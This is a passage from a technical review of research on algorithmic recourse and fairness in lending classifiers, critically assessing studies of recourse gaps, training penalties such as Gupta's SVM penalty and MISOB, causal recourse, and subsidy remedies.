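Cavus and Yardimci conclude that gains in predictive fairness do not automatically carry over to recourse. But reweighting and uniform resampling mostly failed to bring acceptance rates into the fair range, so their larger recourse gaps are weak evidence about the effect of demographic parity. Preferential resampling did bring acceptance rates into that range, and its recourse gaps were smaller on two of the three measures. However, on the Adult dataset it also made qualified women 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to be accepted as qualified men, whereas the ordinary classifiers had kept this ratio within the fair range.

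The statistical evidence is thin, because only the differences in proximity between the methods were significant (p = 0.0016). The p-values for sparsity and minimality were 0.71 and 0.58, so the advantages of preferential resampling could be due to chance. The proximity result may also be weaker than it looks. Cavus and Yardimci say they grouped the results by dataset, but with five datasets and four methods their test statistic cannot exceed 15, and they report 15.29. The test must have separately counted several results from the same dataset, which are not independent.

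Counting negative gaps as zero creates two more problems. Sampling noise can only push the average gap up, which matters most on German Credit, where one group had 14 rejected people and the other 22. The measure also treats the two groups differently. On the home-equity data, the ordinary classifiers accepted people with short credit histories, the supposedly unprivileged group, about 1.7 times as often as the others, so moving towards parity means reducing that group's advantage. If recourse becomes harder for that group as a result, the measure counts the change as a harm, but it would not count an equal change for the other group.

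Cavus and Yardimci suggest that reweighting moves the boundary into regions with few records from the unprivileged group, which makes recourse longer for its members. They did not examine the boundaries, so this remains a hypothesis.

### The program that searches for recourse

The choice of search program made a clearer difference than the choice of model. MOC produced gaps close to zero in proximity and sparsity on all five datasets, while What-If put significantly more of the burden on unprivileged groups. The differences between logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees were not significant, although the difference in proximity was close to significant (p = 0.058).

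A search program can overestimate how much a rejected person must change to be accepted, because the accepted profile it finds may not be the nearest one. What-If can recommend only profiles that already exist in the data. If few accepted people resemble the rejected members of one group, it recommends larger changes to them, and the measured gap grows even though the classifier is the same. Cavus and Yardimci think MOC does better because it doesn't depend on how many similar people are in the training data.

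Recourse may still be unequal when a program doesn't rely on the distribution of the data. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) compares programs' results by gender and race, and reports that the tool built by Ustun and colleagues, which also doesn't rely on that distribution, can give less equal results. The paper's own method, which searches under many possible cost functions at once, usually gave more equal results.

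All three programs in Cavus and Yardimci's study found recourse for every person sampled. But Kothari and colleagues audited the same home-equity data and found that many rejected people had no recourse. Some of the routes the programs found are therefore probably impossible to follow, and a gap in their length is a poor guide to the effort real applicants would need.

### Changing decisions after training

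Barrainkua and colleagues tested Hardt and colleagues' adjustment for equal opportunity. They trained a neural network on the Adult dataset, then applied the version of the adjustment that flips some yes/no decisions at random. They measured social burden with Wachter and colleagues' search method, Growing Spheres and CCHVAE. Growing Spheres samples profiles at increasing distances until the classifier accepts one, and CCHVAE uses a second neural network to stay close to realistic profiles.

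The table shows the social burden of the worse-off group, averaged over ten random splits of the data, with standard deviations.

| Groups compared by | Search program | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Growing Spheres | 4.56 ± 0.01 | 4.96 ± 3.49 |
| Race | Wachter | 1.28 ± 0.14 | 1.55 ± 0.27 |
| Race | CCHVAE | 6.25 ± 0.46 | 11.20 ± 1.89 |
| Gender | Growing Spheres | 4.73 ± 0.39 | 24.46 ± 25.08 |
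| Gender | Wachter | 1.29 ± 0.03 | 1.65 ± 0.39 |
| Gender | CCHVAE | 6.43 ± 0.64 | 12.97 ± 4.20 |

For race, the adjustment reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.08 to 0.00, yet the burden rose with every program and nearly doubled with CCHVAE. Barrainkua and colleagues conclude that making predictions fairer can make recourse worse. (A training method of their own, in the same table, lowered the burden in all six cases.)

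The results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. After the adjustment for race, the lower of the two true positive rates averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.51. That is about the largest deviation such a rate can have, and it means that nearly every run ended with a rate close to zero or one. The gap of 0.00 has a standard deviation of 0.52, which would be impossible if the gap were an average of absolute differences. It is presumably a difference between averages, so the groups' rates may have been far apart in individual runs.

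For gender, the adjustment equalised the true positive rates by accepting almost nobody. Both rates fell to 0.00, one from 0.32 and the other from about 0.40. Equal opportunity did not require this, because randomly rejecting one in five of the accepted people in the group with the higher rate would have brought both rates to 0.32. The reported accuracy of 80% is also puzzling, because a classifier that rejected everyone would be right only about 76% of the time, the share of people in Adult who earn $50,000 or less.

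The same thing happened on other data. On German Credit, with groups divided at age 30, the neural network's true positive rates differed by only two points, but the adjustment cut the lower rate from 75% to 5%. On Give Me Some Credit, it closed a 33-point gap by cutting one group's rate from 63% to about 26% and the other's from 30% to 25%. Barrainkua and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment equalised rates by lowering them for the better-off group. These experiments confirm that a classifier can have equal true positive rates and still impose a heavy social burden. They are only weak evidence that equal opportunity itself increases the burden, because a better adjustment could have equalised the rates without rejecting so many qualified people.

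The effect on inequality between groups depends on the measure. Barrainkua and colleagues also compared groups defined by both race and gender, giving nine comparisons on the Adult dataset. The difference in social burden grew in eight of them, but the difference in population recourse cost shrank in five.

The reported figures do not include the recourse gap, but they allow an estimate of it for gender with Wachter's method. Dividing each group's population recourse cost by its rejection rate gives a gap of between 23 and 28 before the adjustment, depending on which group the classifier accepted more often, and about 21 afterwards. The gap appears to have narrowed, but only because the classifier stopped accepting people. For the other two programs, the same calculation does not show whether the gap narrowed or widened.

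### Constraints imposed during training

Keswani and Celis come closest to testing a constraint that acts during training. They trained linear classifiers on a newer version of Adult, with about 251,000 Californians surveyed in 2019. One of the classifiers had to accept Black people at least as often as white people. In their cost function, people can change only their class of employer, occupation and working hours, and every change has twice the cost for Black people.

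Without the constraint, the acceptance rate for Black people was 11 percentage points lower, and their population recourse cost was 2.23 higher. With the constraint, their acceptance rate was one point higher, and the cost difference halved to 1.12. A fair training method by other researchers reduced the acceptance gap only to 8 points and the cost difference to 1.88.

The constraint clearly changed the distribution of recourse costs, which is evidence against the strong claim that fair prediction leaves recourse unchanged. But part of the improvement comes directly from the higher acceptance rate, and the recourse gap could have narrowed or widened. The remaining difference also depends on the assumption about costs.

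Keswani and Celis also tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds on FICO credit scores, one threshold for each group. Among the pairs with nearly equal acceptance rates, the difference in population recourse cost ranged from 12 score points in favour of Black applicants to 30 points against them. The search included thresholds that reject almost everyone, so a real lender would face a smaller range.

*Equal Improvability* (2022) simulates several rounds of lending decisions. After each round, rejected people improve their scores, with those nearest the threshold improving most, and the lender sets a new threshold for each group. In three of four starting situations, demographic parity left the groups' scores more alike than thresholds chosen for accuracy alone. The exception was the situation where the groups started with the same average score but different spreads, as in the earlier income example.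 Under a different model of how people improve, most existing fairness criteria made the groups' scores less alike. The simulation compares whole distributions of scores, so it doesn't show whether the recourse gap narrowed.

No published experiment appears to have imposed equalised odds or individual fairness during training and then compared recourse costs between groups. The same seems true of demographic parity if the measure is the recourse gap itself.

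### Comparing recourse within subgroups

An average over all rejected women or all rejected men can also hide differences within those groups. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example of ten rejected employees, five of each race, at a company that promotes both races at the same rate. The average cost of recourse is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, and the second is higher only because one person has a cost of 6. If nobody can realistically manage a cost above 2, 80% of the second group can still be promoted, compared with 60% of the first.

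Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared each person in the Adult dataset with a counterfactual self, which requires a causal model. Kavouras and colleagues instead find subgroups that contain both men and women, such as salespeople in their forties, and apply the same change to every rejected member of a subgroup. They then compare the shares of these men and women whom the classifier would accept after the change. This avoids deciding how difficult each change would be.

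An audit of an ordinary logistic regression on the Adult dataset, with no fairness intervention, found that among rejected salespeople aged 41 to 50, moving into management would lead to acceptance for 40% of the men but only 7% of the women. Yet the subgroup counts as fair if we compare average recourse costs among those who have recourse, because that average leaves out everyone who has none. A lender using only this average could report a gap of zero even if most of the women had no route to acceptance.

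The audit also found a subgroup in which men were worse off. Among white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and lived outside a family, getting married would lead to acceptance for 70% of the women, but no change would lead to acceptance for as large a share of the men.

Some of the rankings are sensitive to the audit's settings. In a subgroup of married, full-time clerical workers, eight changes worked for at least 70% of the men, but only two worked for at least 70% of the women. Seven of the men's eight changes worked for exactly 70%, so if the auditor had required 71%, the men would have had one option and the women two. Kavouras and colleagues recommend running the audit with different settings and as many measures as possible. The audit also ranked more than 10,000 subgroups on some measures, so a few large differences would appear by chance. A lender should therefore check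 the worst cases on new data before changing its classifier.

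## Training a classifier for equal recourse

Since fairness constraints on decisions do not reliably equalise recourse, some researchers have added recourse to the training objective. Gupta and colleagues first considered leaving the classifier unchanged and choosing each person's advice so that following it would take the same average effort in each group. This would mean recommending unnecessarily difficult changes to the better-off group, whose members could make easier ones instead, so Gupta and colleagues concluded that the decision boundary has to move.

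### A penalty on unequal distance

Their main method uses a support vector machine, which scores people with a weighted sum, w·x + b, and accepts those who score at least zero. Ordinary training looks for the boundary with the widest margin between people who would repay and people who would not, and charges for each person inside the margin or on the wrong side. Gupta and colleagues add a charge for unequal recourse:

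minimise ½‖w‖² + ν · Σξᵢ + λ · |u|,

where ξᵢ is the amount by which person i breaches the margin, u is the difference between the groups in average score among rejected people, and ν and λ set the prices. Bechavod and Ligett had already penalised differences in average distance, but as a stand-in for error rates. Here the distance is the target.

Everyone in these averages starts on the rejected side of the boundary, so a group's shortfalls cannot cancel out its surpluses, as they can under Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint. The difference u is linear in w and b, which keeps the problem convex. As λ rises, the boundary tilts towards the group further from it.

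The penalty uses the shortfall in the score, but the true distance to the boundary is that shortfall divided by ‖w‖. Halving w and b would therefore halve the penalty without moving the boundary, although the separate penalty for margin violations discourages this. Gupta and colleagues also leave out Ustun and colleagues' restrictions on feasible actions, so their method can bring a group closer to acceptance through a feature that its members cannot change.

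### Why training has to repeat

To calculate u, the lender needs to know whom the classifier rejects, but it hasn't found the classifier yet. Gupta and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary support vector machine and list whom it rejects. They hold that list fixed while they solve the penalised problem, update it from the new classifier's decisions, and solve again. They did this ten times in their experiments.

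They do not prove that the process settles. Suppose the first classifier rejects three older people, who are 1, 2 and 3 units short of the threshold, and three younger people, who are 1, 2 and 6 short. The older group's average is 2 and the younger group's is 3, a gap of 1. The next classifier brings each of the younger three one unit closer, which lowers their average to 2 and closes the gap. But one of them has now reached the threshold and is no longer among the rejected. The other two are 1 and 5 short, an average of 3, so the recourse gap is 1 again.

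### Dividing by the group or by the rejected

Gupta and colleagues define the problem with averages over rejected people only, which gives the recourse gap. The formula they train with is different:

u = Σᵢ gᵢ · rᵢ · (w·xᵢ + b) / nᵢ.

Here gᵢ is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, rᵢ is 1 for people the previous classifier rejected and 0 for everyone else, and nᵢ is the size of person i's whole group. Dividing by nᵢ gives the difference in population recourse cost.

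This is probably more than a slip of notation. If the formula divided by the number of rejected people, each group's average would contain b exactly once and the two terms would cancel. But the published derivation keeps a term for b through to the final programme.

The two targets conflict when rejection rates differ. At the first lending example's rejection rates of 44% and 66%, the penalty disappears only when rejected older people are on average 1.5 times as far from acceptance as rejected younger people.

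Dividing by the whole group does have an advantage when people cross the threshold. If each group in the example with six rejected people has ten members, the younger group's average falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and stays there, because someone who has just reached the threshold adds nothing to the total, whether or not they are counted as rejected.

In their retest, Barrainkua and colleagues found that the average cost among rejected people was similar in both groups, so the software may not follow the printed formula.

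### Results with support vector machines

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, using 5,000 records of Taiwanese credit card customers and 1,000 records from each of the other three datasets. The table shows the percentage by which the average recourse difference fell. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, while a polynomial kernel allows a curved one.

| Dataset and groups | Linear, training | Linear, test | Polynomial, training | Polynomial, test |
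| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit, by sex | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Taiwanese credit cards, by marital status | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| COMPAS, by sex | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit, under 35 or not | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1% and sometimes rose slightly. But much of the improvement did not carry over to new people, especially with the linear classifier. The COMPAS data had 402 features for only 800 training records, so the method could easily overfit. The credit card data had 13 features for 4,000 training records, and the polynomial classifier's result was almost the same on new people. A lender with many records might therefore do better than the German and COMPAS results suggest.

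With a curved boundary, the method measures distance after the kernel has transformed the features, so a 50% reduction in that space might not be a 50% reduction in the income or time that rejected people need. Gupta and colleagues also report no acceptance rates or true positive rates, so we cannot tell from the experiments how equalising recourse affected the fairness of the decisions.

### Reweighting a black box

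Many classifiers have no formula for the distance to their boundary. For these, Gupta and colleagues estimate each person's distance with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's decisions on made-up profiles. They then retrain the classifier with a weight for each rejected person:

weight = shortest distance among the rejected / this person's distance.

Accepted people keep a weight of 1. If three rejected people are at distances 1, 2 and 5, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Misclassifying people with low weights adds less to the new classifier's training loss, so its boundary tends to move towards those who were furthest away.

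Gupta and colleagues describe this as giving lower weights to groups with large recourse costs, but the formula does not use group membership, so an older and a younger person at the same distance from the boundary get the same weight. The method is likely to narrow the recourse gap only if the people furthest from acceptance come mostly from one group. The weights also depend heavily on the person nearest the boundary. If that person is 0.01 away, someone at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.01 and has almost no effect on retraining.

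Across random forests, logistic regression and AdaBoost (which combines many simple classifiers), the gap on test data fell by between 14% and 100%. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 2%, but in some cases by about 7%. The strangest result came from logistic regression on Give Me Some Credit, where the gap fell by 20% on the training data and 100% on the test data. This could be due to small samples or to a retrained classifier that rejects hardly anyone, which is plausible when the method reduces only the weights of rejected people. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many people were rejected, so the cause is unclear.

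### A recourse penalty for neural networks

In *FaiR-N*, Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar penalty for neural networks. Their network produces one raw output for acceptance and one for rejection, and the larger determines the decision. They use the difference between the two to approximate the distance to the boundary, because it takes little computation at every training step. Another term in the objective keeps people away from the boundary on average, so that small changes to a record are less likely to alter the decision.

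They also define fair recourse over rejected people but train on an average over the whole group, counting accepted people as zero. They point out that if every rejected person counted as 1 instead of by their distance, the penalty would become a demographic parity penalty. A network can also remove the penalty by accepting everybody, as happened when they gave the penalty too much weight.

On the Adult data, the method cut the difference between men's and women's true positive rates from 40 percentage points to 5, while accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.8%. The approximate distances are an imperfect measure of recourse, because halving the network's raw outputs would halve them without changing any decision. Sharma and colleagues also searched directly for accepted profiles, and the difference between men's and women's distances to those profiles fell from 0.68 to 0.06. On German Credit, the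 gap in approximate distances was already small, and the method hardly changed it.

Sharma and colleagues included Agarwal and colleagues' reductions algorithm in the comparison on Adult. The algorithm uses no information about recourse, yet the difference in recourse cost was only 0.19. They do not say which fairness constraint they used with it, but they chose it as a method for reducing gaps in error rates.

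### Giving weight to costly mistakes

Barrainkua and colleagues' method, MISOB (short for "minimax social burden"), aims to lower social burden rather than equalise it. After a short period of ordinary training, it searches for the recourse cost of each qualified person whom the classifier rejects. It then retrains with the weights

weightᵢ = 1 + α · N · bᵢ / Σb,

where N is the number of people, α sets the strength of the adjustment, and bᵢ is the recourse cost of a qualified person who was rejected. For everyone else, bᵢ is zero. Suppose four people have burdens of 0, 0, 1 and 3, and α is 0.3. The burdens add up to 4, so the weights are 1, 1, 1.3 and 1.9. The classifier now loses nearly twice as much by rejecting the last person as it would in ordinary training. The search and retraining then repeat.

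The extra weight always adds up to α · N, however small the burdens are. Burdens of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 would give the same four weights. In the experiments, MISOB worked on batches of 256 people. If only one qualified person in a batch was rejected, that person's weight would be 1 + 0.3 × 256, or about 78, so one wrongly recorded outcome could dominate a training step.

MISOB does not use the protected attribute, so a lender can train the classifier once and then check it by race, sex or both together. The lender still needs the attribute for the check. The table shows social burden on the Adult dataset before and after MISOB, with a neural network and α = 0.3.

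| Groups compared by | Search program | Burden of the worse-off group | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Growing Spheres | 4.56 → 3.01 | 0.03 → 0.85 |
| Race | Wachter | 1.28 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.16 |
| Race | CCHVAE | 6.25 → 4.03 | 0.16 → 0.42 |
| Gender | Growing Spheres | 4.73 → 2.59 | 0.54 → 0.33 |
| Gender | Wachter | 1.29 → 0.79 | 0.04 → 0.21 |
| Gender | CCHVAE | 6.43 → 4.18 | 0.57 → 0.77 |

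In the first row, both groups' burdens fell from about 4.5, one to about 3.0 and the other to about 2.2, so both groups were better off but the gap between them grew. Accuracy stayed at 81% or 82% throughout. The difference in acceptance rates grew in every row, from 6 to 12 percentage points in the first, so MISOB moved the classifier away from demographic parity.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from accepting more qualified people. In the first row, the lower of the two groups' true positive rates rose from 27% to 52%. If that group also had the heavier burden, the average recourse cost for its qualified members who were still rejected was about 6.3 both before and after. A lender could also raise the true positive rate by lowering its threshold or giving every qualified person the same extra weight. Barrainkua and colleagues tested neither, so the experiments do not show that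 weighting people by recourse cost improves on these simpler methods.

They found that accuracy can fall when α is above 0.5, and they leave for future work the question of whether the training converges. Accepting nearly everyone also lowers social burden. On German Credit, a linear classifier trained with MISOB and Wachter and colleagues' search accepted at least 91% of each age group, and its burden fell from 1.14 to 0.11. Its accuracy was 67%, which is lower than a lender would get by accepting everyone, since 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks.

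MISOB is also hard for a real lender to use because it requires knowing which rejected people were qualified. Under selective labels, the lender has this information only for people who received loans. It can calculate the burden on past borrowers whom the new classifier would reject, but not on qualified applicants whom the lender has always turned away.

### Training for several aims at once

Comparisons of average recourse cost leave out people who have no recourse. In *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles* (2025), Boxer and Neill of New York University used data on American law students to predict who would do better than average in the first year. The entrance exam score was the only feature a student could change. When they trained a small network to equalise average recourse costs between black and white students,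 the share of rejected students who had any recourse differed between the two groups by 93 percentage points.

They therefore give every person a burden between 0 and 1:

- 0 if the classifier accepts the person;
- tanh(c / 0.2) if the person can gain acceptance at cost c;
- 1 if the person has no recourse.

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A cost of 0.1 becomes a burden of 0.46, and a cost of 0.3 becomes 0.91. Boxer and Neill also use a causal model to estimate the burden each person would have had as a member of the other group. A person's "excess burden" is the amount by which their actual burden exceeds this estimate, or zero if it doesn't.

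The training objective is the sum of the classifier's error, the average burden, the average excess burden, and the difference between groups in average excess burden. The last term compares the groups separately for qualified and unqualified people. Otherwise, low burdens for one group's unqualified members could offset high burdens for the other group's qualified members.

As with the other methods, accepting everybody would remove all the burdens. Boxer and Neill raise the penalty for accepting unqualified people to prevent this, but they warn that if the weights are badly chosen, the classifier that does best on this objective accepts nearly everyone.

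Training is slow because the program that searches for recourse provides no gradient. Instead, the method shifts all the classifier's weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two results to decide which way to move. Each comparison requires four searches per person. Boxer and Neill trained every classifier for 12 hours, although the datasets had only four features and at most 2,421 people, and the networks had two or four hidden units.

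The table shows their results for the law students, averaged over 50 random splits. Balanced error is the average of the two error rates, so guessing scores 50%. The recourse gap covers only rejected people who have recourse.

| Trained for accuracy and | Balanced error | Rejected people with recourse | Group difference in access | Average cost | Recourse gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
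| Nothing else | 41.4% | 77% | 51 points | 0.194 | 0.298 |
| Equal costs | 41.9% | 68% | 93 points | 0.149 | 0.343 |
| Equal error rates | 45.4% | 66% | 10 points | 0.215 | 0.071 |
| Equal costs and error rates | 44.7% | 85% | 6 points | 0.180 | 0.051 |
| The joint objective | 45.0% | 100% | 0 points | 0.119 | 0.018 |

The joint objective gave every rejected student some recourse and had the smallest recourse gap between groups. Training only to reduce that gap produced the largest one. These gaps are averages, and some omit runs in which nobody in a group had recourse, so their exact size is uncertain for every method except the joint objective.

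The third row reports an experiment that seemed to be missing from research on fairness interventions. Boxer and Neill trained classifiers for equal error rates, without any information about recourse, and then measured the recourse gap among rejected people who had a route to acceptance. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, the gap was smaller than under ordinary training in eight of the nine comparisons. Sharma and colleagues' result with the reductions algorithm points the same way. However, the share of rejected people with any recourse fell in six of the nine comparisons.

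On the law school data, the joint objective reduced the classifier's advantage over guessing from 8.6 points under ordinary training to 5.0, a loss of about two-fifths. Equalising the groups seems to account for most of that loss. When Boxer and Neill added only the average burden to the error, 98.5% of rejected students had recourse and the balanced error was 41.7%, almost as low as under ordinary training, but the recourse gap was still 0.215. A lender that mainly wants to avoid leaving people without recourse may therefore have to give up very little accuracy.

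Results on the other two datasets are less informative. One is a simulation of mortgage lending in which a credit score one standard deviation above average raises a person's chance of being qualified from 50% to only about 51%. Every classifier did about as well as guessing, so the simulation cannot show how much accuracy is lost by making recourse fair. The other is German Credit, where the joint objective cut the average recourse cost from 0.083 to 0.055 and the recourse gap from 0.018 to 0.007, while balanced error rose from 40.8% to 42.9%. Rejected applicants could directly change only the size of the loan and their age, so the easier routes to acceptance were to request a different amount or to apply at an older age.

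## Causal recourse and remedies outside the classifier

Most of these training methods assume that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others, but a person who earns more usually saves more and may also spend more.

### When one change brings others

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that approves a loan when

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000.

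An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000, which is $25,000 too little. If each feature changes on its own, the applicant needs either $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But suppose people in this world save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U is the applicant's background variable. Each extra dollar of salary now adds $1 to the score directly and $1.50 through savings, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

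First, the applicant's record gives U = 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. Second, the action sets the salary to $85,000. Third, the equation gives a new balance of 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the score is 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000. Counterfactual fairness uses the same steps but changes the protected attribute instead of the salary.

Karimi and colleagues turn this into a general search for what they call minimal interventions:

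minimise cost(a; x) subject to h(x(a)) = 1,

where x(a) is the person's whole profile after action a has had its effects on other features. The cost covers only what the person deliberately changes. When they scaled each change by the range of the feature, the $10,000 raise cost about half as much as putting $5,000 in the bank, although it moves the applicant further from the original profile. The search can also make use of features that nobody can set directly, such as a credit score, because they respond to changes elsewhere.

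Side effects can also work against the applicant. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) imagine a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, the applicant needs 0.5/(1 − α) more. The required raise doubles to 1 when α is 0.5, and no raise is enough when α is 1 or more. Distance can therefore overstate or understate the effort. Karimi and colleagues prove that advice based on distance is generally reliable only when the features a person changes don't influence any others.

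They also compared distance-based and causal advice for 50 rejected people, using a causal model fitted to part of the German Credit data. Following the distance-based advice took 39% more effort on average with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the distance-based advice, but only one year under the causal advice if he also borrowed $800 less. The causal search can also choose the actions that the distance-based search recommends, so it was bound to do at least as well. Only the size of the difference is informative, and it depends on the fitted causal model.

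### Fair causal recourse for groups and individuals

Side effects matter for fairness when they differ between groups. Suppose an older and a younger applicant both have the $75,000 salary and $25,000 balance from the example. The older one would save 30% of any raise, but the younger one would save only 10%, because rent takes more of it. They are equally far from acceptance, but the older applicant needs a raise of $10,000 and the younger one needs about $16,700.

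Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore replace distance with causal recourse cost, r(x), the lowest cost of any action that leads to acceptance once its side effects are included. Group-level fair causal recourse requires the average of r(x) among rejected people to be the same in every group. This is equivalent to a recourse gap of zero with a better measure of effort. It still does not account for how many people in each group are rejected, which is Barrainkua and colleagues' objection to the ordinary recourse gap.

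The individual version compares each person with their counterfactual self in another group. It requires

r(x) = r(x(A←a′)) for every person x and every other group a′,

with the person's background variables held fixed.

Equal average recourse costs across groups do not guarantee fairness to individuals, because individual disadvantages can cancel out in the averages. In the proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a bank looks at a single yes/no feature, X, and accepts people with X = 1. A background variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one group X equals U, and in the other it equals 1 − U. Half of each group is rejected, and every rejected person needs the same change, so the average recourse cost is the same in both groups. But anyone the bank rejects would have had X = 1 in the other group, and so a recourse cost of zero.

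Under the individual definition, even the weaker sense in which recourse is "orthogonal" to fair prediction holds in only one direction. Individually fair causal recourse implies counterfactual fairness. An accepted person has a recourse cost of zero and a rejected person does not, so someone and their counterfactual self can have equal costs only if the bank gives both the same decision. Individually fair causal recourse also implies demographic parity if the background variables have the same distribution in every group, as these models assume. Counterfactual fairness does not imply fair recourse, because the earlier example with unequal spreads of income is counterfactually fair even though the recourse cost is twice as high in one group.

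### Leaving out what the protected attribute influences

A bank can guarantee individually fair causal recourse by using only features that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or through other features. A person and their counterfactual self then have identical values for everything the classifier sees, and any action changes those values in the same way for both. The easiest successful action is therefore the same for both, provided that they can take the same actions with the same effort. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that this condition fails if, for example, the law or social pressure keeps one group out of certain jobs.

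The bank needs to know only which features influence which, not the exact equations. But age and sex influence so many features that excluding them all may leave little to predict with. To recover some of the lost information, the bank could replace each excluded feature with its background variable. In the earlier savings example, it would use savings after subtracting older people's extra $4,000.

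Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested these options on simulated data with three features, two of which depended on the protected attribute. They trained on 500 records and measured recourse for 50 rejected people from each group. The table shows the results for linear support vector machines on a dataset where the features did not influence one another.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy | Distance gap | Causal cost gap | Largest individual difference |
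| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All features and the protected attribute | 86.5% | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| The same, with Gupta and colleagues' penalty | 68.1% | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1.36 |
| Only the uninfluenced feature | 65.5% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |
| The uninfluenced feature and background variables | 86.5% | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0 |

The restriction lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about as much, from 86.7% to 65.3%. When the features did influence one another linearly, the accuracies in the first three rows were 89.5%, 66.8% and 67.4%.

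The background variables restored the accuracy, but the researchers used the true values, which they knew only because they had generated the data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. A real bank would have to infer the values from a causal model. Their set-up also treats background variables as fixed, so rejected people could gain acceptance through only one of the three features. The published figures are differences in cost, so recourse may have become equal by becoming harder for everyone.

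The last row shows an individual difference of zero but a sizeable group gap. This should not happen in a large population, because the classifier uses only variables with the same distribution in both groups. The gap presumably comes from the sample. The researchers balanced it by group and by outcome, which can make the distributions of background variables differ between the groups.

Gupta and colleagues' method had low accuracy largely because it used a linear boundary. With the type of boundary selected by cross-validation, the method reached 86.4% on the same dataset but fell to 60.5% on the linear dataset with causal links.

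Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that distance is an inaccurate measure of unequal recourse when features influence one another. Their theory supports this better than their simulations do. In the table, Gupta and colleagues' method has gaps of 0.04 and 0.28 on the two measures for a dataset in which no feature influences another. Some of the difference between these gaps must come from the different units and from the search for actions, which tried only 15 values per feature.

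### The Adult study

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also examined the Adult data, where acceptance means a prediction of high income. They divided people into eight groups by sex, age (under 38 or not) and nationality (US or not), and sampled ten rejected people from each. They compared each of the 80 people with seven counterfactual versions of that person, one in each of the other groups. They took the causal graph from earlier research and used neural networks to estimate its equations. The classifier did not use the protected attributes.

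The largest difference between groups was 0.89 by distance and 33.32 by causal cost. These are on different scales, so the larger number is not evidence of a larger inequality. The widest gap by distance was between older American men and older non-American women, while the widest by causal cost was between older American women and older non-American women.

Individuals' recourse costs differed from those of their counterfactual selves by 24.32 on average and 61.53 at most. The largest difference was for an older non-American woman who worked 25 hours a week without pay. The lowest-cost action found for her was to work 92 hours a week, at 67.0. As an older American man, she could have been accepted by getting a professional degree and a job at a private employer, at a cost of 5.5. Most of the difference came from nationality, since her cost would have been 6.4 as an American woman and 61.7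 as a non-American man.

These figures depend heavily on how the study measures cost. Going from 25 to 92 hours is an increase of 67, so each weekly hour apparently counts as one unit, while a professional degree counts as only about five or six. Few people would agree that a degree takes less effort than working seven more hours a week. With a more realistic scale, the differences could shrink or reverse. With ten people per group, the sample is also small for reporting maximum differences and gives only a rough average. The study shows that such an audit is possible on real data, but it is weak evidence of how unequal recourse is.

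### Subsidies instead of a new classifier

Every remedy discussed so far changes the classifier, which puts the cost on the lender. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead propose "societal interventions", such as subsidies or tax breaks, that change people's circumstances.

The researchers return to the example with unequal spreads of income, where rejected older people are $16,000 short on average and rejected younger people $8,000. They say that only a constant classifier, which accepts everybody or nobody, would make recourse perfectly fair here. This is true if the bank uses a single income cut-off. With separate cut-offs, it could close the gap between the group averages, for example by lowering the older group's cut-off by about $36,000. It would then accept 96% of older applicants, almost half of whom would default, and the recourse individuals need would still differ from what their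 counterfactual selves would need.

The proposed subsidy leaves the cut-off where it is. An older person's income relative to the cut-off becomes

X = 2U + s if U is below t, and X = 2U otherwise,

where s is the subsidy and t the threshold for receiving it, both in units of $10,000. To leave the bank's decisions unchanged, t must be at most zero and s at most −2t. The researchers' main example sets t = −0.75 and s = 1.5, so every older person who is more than $15,000 short receives $15,000.

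About 23% of older people qualify for the subsidy, or 45% of those the bank rejects. The average shortfall among rejected older people falls from $16,000 to about $9,200, and the gap between the groups falls from $8,000 to about $1,200. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that the subsidy makes the required effort "the same", which is only approximately true. The subsidy costs about $3,400 per older person, counting those who receive nothing.

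This threshold closes more of the gap than any other and costs the most. Paying $5,000 to the 40% of older people who are more than $5,000 short narrows the gap by less, about $4,000, and so does paying $30,000 to the 7% who are more than $30,000 short. Either option costs about $2,000 per older person. The costs match because nobody crosses the cut-off, so each dollar paid reduces the group's total shortfall by one dollar. The choice between the two options is therefore about who should receive the money. If the budget is too small to pay everyone who qualifies, the researchers suggest choosing recipients at random.

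A fixed payment with a threshold leaves people whose shortfall is just under the threshold much worse off than people just over it. Someone $15,100 short ends up only $100 short, while someone $14,900 short gets nothing and stays $14,900 short. Paying each rejected older person half of their shortfall would avoid this and close the gap completely, for individuals as well as groups, at a cost of about $4,000 per older person.

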